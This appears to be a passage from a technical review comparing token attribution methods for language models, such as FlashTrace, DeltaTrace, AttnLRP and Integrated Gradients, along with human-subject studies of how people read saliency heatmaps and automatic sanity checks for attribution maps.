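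With IG, the map of a summed output is exactly the sum of the separate maps, but FlashTrace's shortcut is an approximation because contributions to different target tokens can cancel before the software measures their size. Pan and colleagues compared the shortcut with an exhaustive version that treats every reasoning token separately, using 100 questions from MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds. The shortcut made the maps slightly worse, with a RISE score of 0.128 compared with 0.116 for the exhaustive version (lower is better).

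FlashTrace's headline speed-up of more than 130 times is relative to IFR, not IG. For a target span of 5,000 tokens after a 100-token prompt, IFR took over 38 minutes and FlashTrace under 20 seconds. The figure of more than 10 hours for IG comes from the paper's introduction and is for explaining the response one token at a time. IG has no deletion score in the quality tests because it ran out of memory on most examples, even though the texts were only about 1,000 tokens long and the machine had 400 GB of graphics memory. The software may have been running many IG steps at once, in which case smaller batches would have avoided the problem.

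The speed-up also depends heavily on the length of the target span. Pan and colleagues ran a separate test on HotpotQA, another dataset of questions that require combining facts, where the answers are short. The table includes AttnLRP, which uses a modified backward pass.

| Length of text | Method | Seconds | RISE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 tokens | AttnLRP | 1.19 | 0.383 |
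| 2,048 tokens | IFR | 5.10 | 0.059 |
| 2,048 tokens | FlashTrace | 3.58 | 0.036 |
| 4,096 tokens | AttnLRP | 2.63 | 0.232 |
| 4,096 tokens | IFR | 12.71 | 0.040 |
| 4,096 tokens | FlashTrace | 9.12 | 0.025 |

FlashTrace is only about 1.4 times as fast as IFR here. AttnLRP is about three times as fast as FlashTrace but has much worse deletion scores.

FlashTrace also needs the attention weights of every layer, and the memory needed to store them grows with the square of the text's length. On a 4-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token text, recomputing the weights layer by layer cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB but made the method 42% slower. Pan and colleagues advise treating FlashTrace's maps as rough guides when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, because the summing that makes the method fast also blurs small contributions.

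### Reasoning tokens that absorb the credit

When a model reasons before answering, attribution methods tend to assign most of the importance to the reasoning and little to the prompt. Pan and colleagues measured this effect on only one example, so its size could be quite different on other tasks.

FlashTrace deals with this by repeating the attribution in what Pan and colleagues call recursive hops. It first scores the prompt and the reasoning by their contribution to the answer. It then makes the reasoning tokens the new target, weighted by the scores they have just received, and finds out which tokens contributed to them. Suppose the initial attribution gives 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and one hop traces 40% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt's total is then

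0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46

Another hop with the same split would add 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.216, for a total of about 0.68. Hops take little compute because they reuse the stored activations.

The evidence that hops improve the maps is weak. On MoreHopQA, RISE was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, while MAS was 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209. Pan and colleagues say that one hop significantly improves faithfulness, but these differences are too small to support that. The test may also be poor at detecting improvement. It deletes only prompt tokens, so RISE depends on their order and not on how much credit went to the reasoning. For example, raising two prompt tokens from 6% and 4% of the credit to 30% and 20% does not change their order.

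DeltaTrace avoids the problem by explaining the reasoning and the answer as one fixed response. Only prompt tokens change between its two runs, so only they can receive credit. The map shows which parts of the prompt supported the reasoning and the answer together. To find what determined the final answer alone, a reader would still have to trace it back through the reasoning.

### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, compares a run on the original prompt with a run on the masked prompt. For every operation in the network, it uses the inputs and outputs from both runs to write the change in the operation's output as a weighted sum of the changes in its inputs.

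For an operation with one input, the weight is the secant slope between the two runs. Multiplication needs a rule for dividing the credit, because both inputs may have changed. DeltaTrace multiplies each input's change by the average value of the other input:

Δ(pv) = v̄ Δp + p̄ Δv

Suppose an attention weight p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while a value v rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. The formula attributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to p and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to v, which add up to 1.6. Tangent slopes at the final point would attribute 1.2 to each, a total of 2.4.

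A single reverse pass combines these weights from the output back to the prompt, just as an ordinary backward pass combines slopes. Each operation divides up exactly the change it is responsible for, so nothing is lost or added on the way. If Aᵢ is the score of prompt token i and F is the response's log-probability, then

Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(original prompt) − F(masked prompt)

Liang and colleagues call this the conservation identity. It is the same property as completeness in IG, but it doesn't require choosing a number of steps.

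On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace with one hop took 12.16, or roughly 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. The model itself probably takes up about 16 GB of each figure, so the extra memory the methods need differs proportionally more than the totals do.

The quality tests covered 1,243 examples in 13 tasks. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was on competition mathematics problems, where its RISE score was 0.232 and FlashTrace's was 0.349 (lower is better). Six of the tasks involve finding facts hidden among distracting text. FlashTrace had the better RISE score on the three that involve finding the values of several keys, and DeltaTrace on the three that involve finding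 several values of one key. DeltaTrace ranked more of the known evidence near the top on all six. Liang and colleagues compared only these two methods on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, and DeltaTrace had the better RISE score on 9 of the 13 tasks. Neither comparison included IG.

### Modified backward passes: AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It treats the output score as an amount of relevance and passes it backward through the network, and each operation divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. In a linear layer, output j is zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, so input i gets the fraction xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ of that output's relevance Rⱼ.

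An efficient implementation replaces relevance with the ratio gⱼ = Rⱼ / zⱼ. The relevance of input i then becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

The sum on the right is exactly the one an ordinary backward pass uses to carry slopes through a linear layer. AttnLRP is therefore gradient times input with a modified gradient, and the software can compute it by running a standard backward pass with a few altered slopes and multiplying by the input at the end.

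The main alterations correct errors that gradient times input makes:

- **Activation functions.** AttnLRP uses f(x)/x instead of the slope at x. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has an output of 1.76 and a slope of 1.09 at x = 2. Gradient times input gives 2.18, while the altered slope of 0.88 gives the correct 1.76.
- **Products.** AttnLRP halves the slopes. For 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input gives 6 to each number, a total of 12, while the halved slopes give 3 to each.
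- **Normalisation.** These layers divide a vector by a measure of its size, and AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant.

An AttnLRP map takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. The modified slopes depend only on the forward pass, so one backward pass can start from the sum of many outputs and give the sum of their separate maps. AttnLRP therefore doesn't have to be slow on long responses. Pan and colleagues ran all their baselines one output token at a time, which makes the amount of computation grow with the length of the answer.

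Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) present a similar method, LTP, in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. LTP starts from the vector that the model uses to score the target token and carries it backward through the network. At the input, it multiplies the resulting vector by each token's embedding to get that token's score. When credit could go to several paths through an operation, such as the two factors of a product, LTP weights the paths so that the weights add up to 1. It handles softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into weights, as AttnLRP does, and Jantsch and colleagues note that this breaks exact completeness.

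The same two passes also score the model's internal components, such as individual neurons. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces one component's activation, reruns the model and measures the effect, so it needs a forward pass for each component. LTP takes much less compute when a user wants scores for thousands of components.

### Jacobian Scopes

The methods in *Jacobian Scopes* use ordinary gradients at the original input, with no path. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of slopes showing how each number in the model's final vector y responds to each number in the embedding of token t. Computing the whole table would take thousands of backward passes, so the user instead chooses a direction v for y, and one backward pass from v·y gives every token the score ‖vᵀJₜ‖₂. This score is the largest rate at which a small change to the token's embedding could move y in that direction.

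There are three versions, which differ in the choice of v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen token.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction that changes the whole probability distribution over next tokens the most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself, which controls how confident the model is.

In an example on an RTX A4000 graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds.

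In the paper, IG takes about 20 times as much computation as Semantic Scope because it was run with 20 points on the path. According to the paper, the distortion in IG's maps comes from points near the all-zero baseline, where the model's attention collapses onto the first few tokens, a known effect called an attention sink.

The paper's own measurements show that IG did worse than Semantic Scope on only some models. The researchers tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on translation and on predicting the last word of a passage. They zeroed the top-scored tokens and recorded the drop in log-probability. On Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing IG's top-scored tokens lowered the log-probability of the last word by an average of 0.69, compared with 1.16 for Semantic Scope. But IG beat Semantic Scope in five of the twelve combinations of model and task, including all four with Qwen models. It also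 had the best result of any method on translation with Gemma 3 4B, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the top-scored tokens with padding tokens instead of zeros.

This comparison also leaves out one of IG's main advantages, which is that its signed scores add up to the change in the output. *Jacobian Scopes* scores each token by the length of its vector of IG values instead of their sum, so the scores have no sign and no longer add up to that change. For example, if a token's embedding has two numbers with IG values of 3 and −3, their sum is 0 but the vector's length is about 4.2. The test measures how well this version of IG ranks tokens, but not how useful IG's signed scores are.

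### HETA: spending more to improve the map

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, go in the opposite direction and add computation to improve faithfulness. Their score for token i has three parts:

score = Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much information can flow from the token to the target through attention. Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change with the token's embedding. Iᵢ measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the software masks the token.

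Curvature can reveal an effect that the gradient misses. The function x² has a slope of zero at x = 0, but its second derivative is 2, which shows that the output will change as x moves away. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian) would have more than 4 trillion entries. HETA estimates the part it needs by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which software can do without building the table.

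Curvature doesn't help where a function is flat over a region. Pramanik and colleagues motivate the use of curvature with log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is almost zero for very negative x. But at x = −5, the slope is 0.0067 and the second derivative is just as small, at 0.0066. In the earlier ReLU example, where the output levels off before the input reaches 2, both derivatives at 2 are zero, so only the masking term would detect the effect.

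For texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples. Splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens cut this to 690 seconds but lowered the deletion score from 0.58 to 0.54 (here, higher is better). Combining the windows with a simplified estimate of the Hessian cut the time to 580 seconds, with a score of 0.55. In a similar test on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the full method took 1,280 seconds.

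These times look too short for the method as described. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for IG, one forward pass of GPT-J over 2,048 tokens takes about 0.12 seconds, so the reported 1.28 seconds per example is enough for about ten passes. Masking each token in turn needs about 2,000 passes, or roughly four minutes per example. Reusing the computation for the tokens before the masked one would only halve that. The experiments may have masked only some tokens, or the reported times may not include all of the computation. The paper also reports the same time, 455 seconds, for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

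HETA does better than IG in the paper's tests, by a margin that depends on the measure. For GPT-J on a task about connections between distant words, HETA scores 10.3 and IG 1.87 on a measure that weakens tokens in proportion to their attribution scores. On an ordinary deletion test for the same model and task, HETA scores 0.60 and IG 0.52.

### Comparing results across papers

The times in these papers come from different machines. Pan and colleagues used five A800 chips, Pramanik and colleagues used one A100, and Liang and colleagues ran their test of longer responses on a MetaX chip. The target also varies from one token to thousands. Dividing one paper's time by another's is therefore a poor way to compare the methods. The number of passes is a better guide, although it leaves out differences in memory and software.

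Quality scores are also hard to compare between papers. Pan and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both tested IFR and FlashTrace on a task that follows variable assignments through a text, and measured how many of the tokens known to matter ranked in the top tenth. In Pan and colleagues' tests, IFR found 13.6% of them and FlashTrace 69.8%. Liang and colleagues got the opposite order, with 81.2% for IFR and 72.4% for FlashTrace. A likely reason is that Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, so the question and instructions could not take top places. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests, IFR did worse than random scores on two of three datasets.

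The models are also small by current standards, most with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, appears only in the HETA experiments, which computed second derivatives in just its last six layers. The leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger. A method that needs three passes on a small model also needs three on a large one, but each pass will take more time and memory. These experiments don't show whether the maps would be as faithful on larger models. Outsiders could not check this on most commercial models, because all of these methods need access to the model's internal values.

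### Whether IG is worth its price

Computing one IG map of a whole response takes less than the 10 hours given earlier, because 50 steps require only 50 forward and 50 backward passes. DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one reverse pass, plus roughly the work of two more forward passes to recompute activations. If all the passes take about the same time, IG takes about 20 times as long. Under the earlier assumptions, 1,000 maps of 5,000-token responses would take about 13 hours with IG and 40 minutes with DeltaTrace, but the difference hardly matters for a handful of maps.

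| Method | Passes for one map of a whole response | Signed scores | Scores add up to the change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | Yes | Nearly, with enough steps |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 reverse, plus recomputation | Yes | Exactly |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Yes | Not exactly |
| FlashTrace | 1 forward, plus work on stored activations | No | No |

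The main argument for IG is completeness. Its scores are in the units of the output, so a user can add up the scores of a paragraph's tokens to find how much that paragraph raised or lowered the log-probability of the response. Rankings from FlashTrace or Jacobian Scopes can't be used this way. However, DeltaTrace also has completeness, so this property alone no longer justifies running IG for 50 steps.

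IG still has the advantage that its scores depend only on the function the network computes, not on how the network computes it. For F = x²y, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, IG gives ⅔ to x and ⅓ to y. DeltaTrace's rule for products gives ½ to each if the network computes (x × x) × y, but ¾ to x and ¼ to y if it computes x × (x × y). All three answers add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to DeepLIFT. This dependence on how the function is computed matters most to someone who wants to use the exact scores. The example doesn't show how large the effect is in a full language model.

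IG's completeness gap also helps users detect when they have used too few steps. DeltaTrace's scores add up by design, so checking their sum can expose a software error but can't show whether the credit is divided poorly.

The evidence on whether the extra passes produce better rankings is mixed. In *Jacobian Scopes*, IG and gradient times input were almost equal on the Qwen models, so the 20 points on the path gained nothing. Jantsch and colleagues found a clear benefit on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the probability of the correct next token when the model kept only the top-scored tokens, and subtracted the probability when it lost them. A higher number is better:

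| Task | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | IG | LTP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual statements | 10.8 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Questions about a passage | −3.3 | 29.2 | 61.6 | 74.8 |
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 |

IG beat both simpler gradient methods on all three tasks, but LTP did better still with only one forward and one backward pass. Averaging the attention weights, which needs no backward pass, also beat IG on the questions about a passage, with a score of 72.4.

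These results give little reason to spend extra compute on IG to find the most important tokens. The choice is less clear for someone who needs signed amounts, because none of these papers compares IG with DeltaTrace. A fair test would give both methods the same summed log-probability and the same masked prompt, and run IG in batches small enough to fit in memory.

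## Experiments with people who read attribution maps

Few-pass methods shorten the time needed to compute a map but not the time needed to read it. Whether a map is worth reading depends on what people learn from it. Researchers have tested what people learn mainly by comparing people who see heatmaps with people who don't. Most of these experiments use images, and many use Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that produces a coarse heatmap from one of the last layers of an image network.

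### Judging whether the model is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 online participants to judge whether an image network had labelled photographs correctly. Each person saw 30 photographs, each with the network's label and confidence. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the label's score. A fourth group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the network. The fifth group saw, for each photograph, three similar training photographs with the same label.

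| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet photographs | Accuracy, dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The network was wrong on two thirds of these images, and the researchers had altered half of those slightly to fool it. They also estimated accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the network is usually right. Accepting every label above a confidence threshold gave 80.8%. People who saw only the confidence scored 84.8%, and people with heatmaps scored up to 88.8%. The prominent-object map helped here too, so some of the benefit probably came from pointing at the object rather than from information about the network. On ordinary dog photographs, every heatmap group did worse than the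 network alone.

IG is missing from the table because Nguyen and colleagues dropped it after a pilot study, judging its maps too noisy to be useful. They also cite an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which IG heatmaps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs.

They then checked whether automatic scores predict how much a map helps. All three scores measure how well the map's bright area matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their correlations with people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. These scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing people, but the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Each combination of image and map had only about two viewers on average, and such noisy measurements pull a correlation towards zero. The comparison also used only images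 that the network had labelled correctly, and people could judge many of those from the photograph alone.

Heatmaps can also make people too ready to agree with a model. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction, without the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

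In another study, people saw maps for four candidate species and picked the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so the maps barely helped people correct the model's mistakes. Guessing is the only comparison, because people without maps or species names would have had no basis for choosing. Participants still liked having explanations. To switch to a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

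*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to put numbers on vague qualities, which different people do very differently. This criticism applies less to the four-map task, because that task has a right answer.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured simulatability, or how well someone who has seen explanations can predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. They recruited 1,150 online workers for sessions of 5 to 8 minutes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the model's predictions for them, with or without maps, and then predicted the model's output for seven new images. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map could not give away the answer. A control group studied maps of visually striking areas, computed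 without using the model.

The three tasks each used a different model. The first model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests.

| Maps shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
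| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Striking areas, model not used | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| IG | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, was the only method that gave a statistically significant improvement in both the wolf and leaf tasks. IG gave one only in the leaf task. In the wolf task, Grad-CAM gave a large gain of 21 points after people looked at 15 maps, which is good evidence that people can learn something true about a model from heatmaps. The striking-area maps brought no such gain, so having a colourful map to look at was not enough to produce it.

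No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A reader who sees a bright patch on a fox's ear can't tell whether the model uses the ear's shape, size or colour. With the wolves, it is enough to see that the snow is highlighted. In support of this, they found, though on only three tasks, that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. They also scored the maps with a deletion test, and the methods with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

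The results outside images are mixed as well. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tables, and only two clearly improved people's predictions. One was LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, when it was used on tables. The other was a method that shows similar examples. Nguyen and colleagues list several earlier studies in which highlighting improved people's decisions, such as whether a review was fake or whether a film review was positive. But they note that in one of these studies, by Bansal and colleagues, the gain came from people accepting the model's answers more often, whether or not the answers were right.

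*CoAX* (2026) describes how people use attribution scores for tabular data, drawn as coloured bars. Participants learned that the total of the bars indicated the prediction, but they mostly looked at the largest bars and considered the rest only in close cases. One participant just counted the bars of each colour. Some stopped using the bars after making wrong predictions from them. If readers of IG maps behave the same way, many will make little use of completeness.

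### Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out

Developers often want a map to reveal a problem they don't yet suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and only some participants knew that there might be an irrelevant signal.

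Among participants who had not been warned about irrelevant signals, those who saw only predictions gave both the flawed model and the sound one a median rating of 4. The SmoothGrad group gave the flawed model 3 and the sound one 4. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. That seems fair as a judgment of whether the maps would have kept a bad model out of use, but the lower rating suggests that some readers noticed something. The warning did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating further. The only group to reject the flawed model had received the warning and used a method that tests for a named concept.

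A suspicious highlight can also be a false alarm. *Feature salience* (2026) compares image models for which a watermark was a useful clue in training with models for which it was useless or absent. All the attribution methods it tests, including IG, give high importance to watermarks in every case. Some models do rely on watermarks, so a developer who sees one highlighted could easily conclude that the model at hand does too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods can reveal unknown irrelevant signals after all, but it compares explanations automatically, so it doesn't show that a person would notice the signals.

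### Misreading heatmaps over text

People can misread a heatmap even when its scores are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random, so word length was unrelated to the scores, and any effect of length on the ratings was a misreading.

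The colour had by far the largest effect, so people did read the heatmaps, but other things also changed their ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because people mixed in their own view of what should matter.

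One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why punctuation would matter. Discounting highlights that seem odd is a problem in debugging, where they may be the most useful thing on the map, as with the name "charles" in Sundararajan and colleagues' question classifier.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and again found effects of word length, sentence length and order. A third study, with 60 people, used real IG scores. Word length still distorted the ratings, but sentence length and order had no significant effect. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours reduced the drift over time.

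A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 100 online workers and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, whereas a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. With scores from a real model, the word to the right had this kind of influence instead. The researchers therefore present their results as proof that such effects exist, not as a rule for correcting them. Scoring single tokens, which are often only parts of words, may make the problem worse. Merging tokens into phrases, as Tenney and colleagues' tool allows, should reduce it.

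There is much less evidence on maps for current language models. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool tried by 18 computer science undergraduates, who gave its attribution heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest score in the study. The score shows that the students found the heatmap awkward, but not whether it helped them understand the model.

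### Expert readers

Researchers have studied doctors more than any other experts. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Of the 34 studies that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, many of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the result depends on the comparison.

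In one study that Ud Din and colleagues count as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Almost all the improvement came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points gained by adding the map were not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

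Some smaller studies found larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. The heatmaps always came second, so the radiologists may have been faster partly because they had already seen the scans. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* has better comparisons, with six ophthalmologists working alone, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction plus boxes around the evidence. However, three of the six co-wrote the paper.

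*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a case in which a map may have helped. The AI correctly suggested Noonan syndrome from a photograph of a face, and clinicians who also saw explanations improved their answers more than those who saw only the prediction. An expert thought the heatmap had drawn attention to the slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers picked this case because the two groups differed so much on it, so it is weak evidence of how often maps help.

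In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, however, surgeons gave the heatmap the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations they compared. One complained that it showed which areas the model focused on but not the model's confidence. Another noted that it highlighted obvious boundaries more than the neighbouring areas, which are the most dangerous in surgery.

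Medical expertise does not seem to protect people from following a wrong model. Only six of the 51 studies in the review directly tested safety. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI answers that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. Only two of the six found that explanations made decisions safer, and both used explanations designed for that purpose.

### Crowd workers and trained researchers

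Unlike most of these participants, a researcher who debugs a language model knows how the model works, can spend days on one question, and can change the input and run the model again. A crowd worker in a seven-minute session has none of these advantages, and could not have traced odd scores to a network's architecture as Sundararajan and colleagues did. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

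The few experiments with trained readers do not settle whether attribution maps help them. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 68.0%, and the six who saw similar photographs scored 76.7%. With so few people, the gap could be chance, and no group worked without explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students in computer vision each rated 60 gradient maps for how informative they were and how much trust they inspired. Such ratings measure plausibility, and in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

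The case for still testing maps with people is that explanations exist to help them, and an accurate map that nobody can use explains little. But as Jacovi and Goldberg warn, better decisions do not prove that a map is faithful. Testing a method on people need not cost much, since one of Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM studies cost $70, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls controlled studies with people difficult to scale. Both points seem right, because the $70 covered a test of one method on one task, and a new model or task needs another study.

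### Reading 10,000 maps

Adding a visual aid can slow readers down or speed them up. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per chest X-ray when software drew boxes around suspected lesions, but they were more accurate. In *HoT* (2025), people who checked a language model's answers took 47 seconds on average when the key facts were highlighted, nearly 25% less than without highlights. The language model produced those highlights itself, so the time savings may not carry over to gradient-based scores.

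In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants looked at the explanations for only a few seconds and missed an attention test hidden in them. By contrast, each participant in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) spent about 5.5 hours working with sleep recordings. Explanations added to the time, and participants differed considerably in how long they took.

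Suppose a developer wants to look through 10,000 maps, each for a 1,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token response. The reading times below are hypothetical and assume 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens.

| What the person does | Time per map | Time for 10,000 maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glances at the brightest words | 30 seconds | 83 hours |
| Reads the prompt with its colours | 3 minutes | 500 hours |
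| Reads the prompt and the response | 18 minutes | 3,000 hours |

Under the earlier assumptions, computing these maps would take about 133 hours with IG and 7 hours with DeltaTrace. With DeltaTrace, even the quickest reading takes 12 times as long as computing the maps. More chips can shorten the computation, but each extra reader has to learn the task, and readers may disagree.

Reading a sample helps if the problem is common. If 1% of the maps show it, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and glancing at all 300 takes two and a half hours. If only one map in 1,000 shows it, the same chance requires a sample of 3,000, which takes 25 hours. The reader also has to recognise the problem from what may be a single example.

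Checking false alarms can take longer than reading the maps. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 maps show a real problem, and that a reader notices 70 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900. The reader then has 70 real finds and 990 false alarms. If checking each flagged map by rerunning the model takes ten minutes, the checks take 177 hours, about twice as long as glancing at all the maps. A reader who skips the checks has 1,060 flagged maps, 93% of them flagged wrongly.

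## Automatic tests that score a map without a reader

Several tests can score an attribution map without a reader. In most of them, a program alters the model or the input and measures how much the map or the output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the requirement that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. The paper's parameter-randomisation check replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random. At each stage, the program recomputes the map and compares it with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is about 0 if the two maps put the pixels in unrelated orders.

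The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird", so people could easily miss the problem.

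With IG, the bird's shape remained visible after the program had scrambled several groups of layers, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The absolute scores stayed similar because each IG score is the average slope multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline, and that difference doesn't depend on the network. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the baseline is black. If their average slopes are 1, −1 and 1 in the trained network and −1, 1 and 1 in the scrambled one, the scores change from 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 to −0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but their absolute values stay the same. A heatmap of absolute values, like the one in TensorFlow's fireboat tutorial, therefore hides the signs, which are the part of an IG map that depends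 most on what the network learned.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Again, the IG maps changed mainly in sign, and the outline of a handwritten digit was still easy to see.

Failing these checks is strong evidence against a method. Passing them shows little, because even a program that turned the weights into random noise would pass, since its output would change completely with the weights. The checks also can't show whether a particular map is accurate, so they are mainly useful for ruling out bad methods before anyone relies on them.

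### Deleting tokens one step at a time

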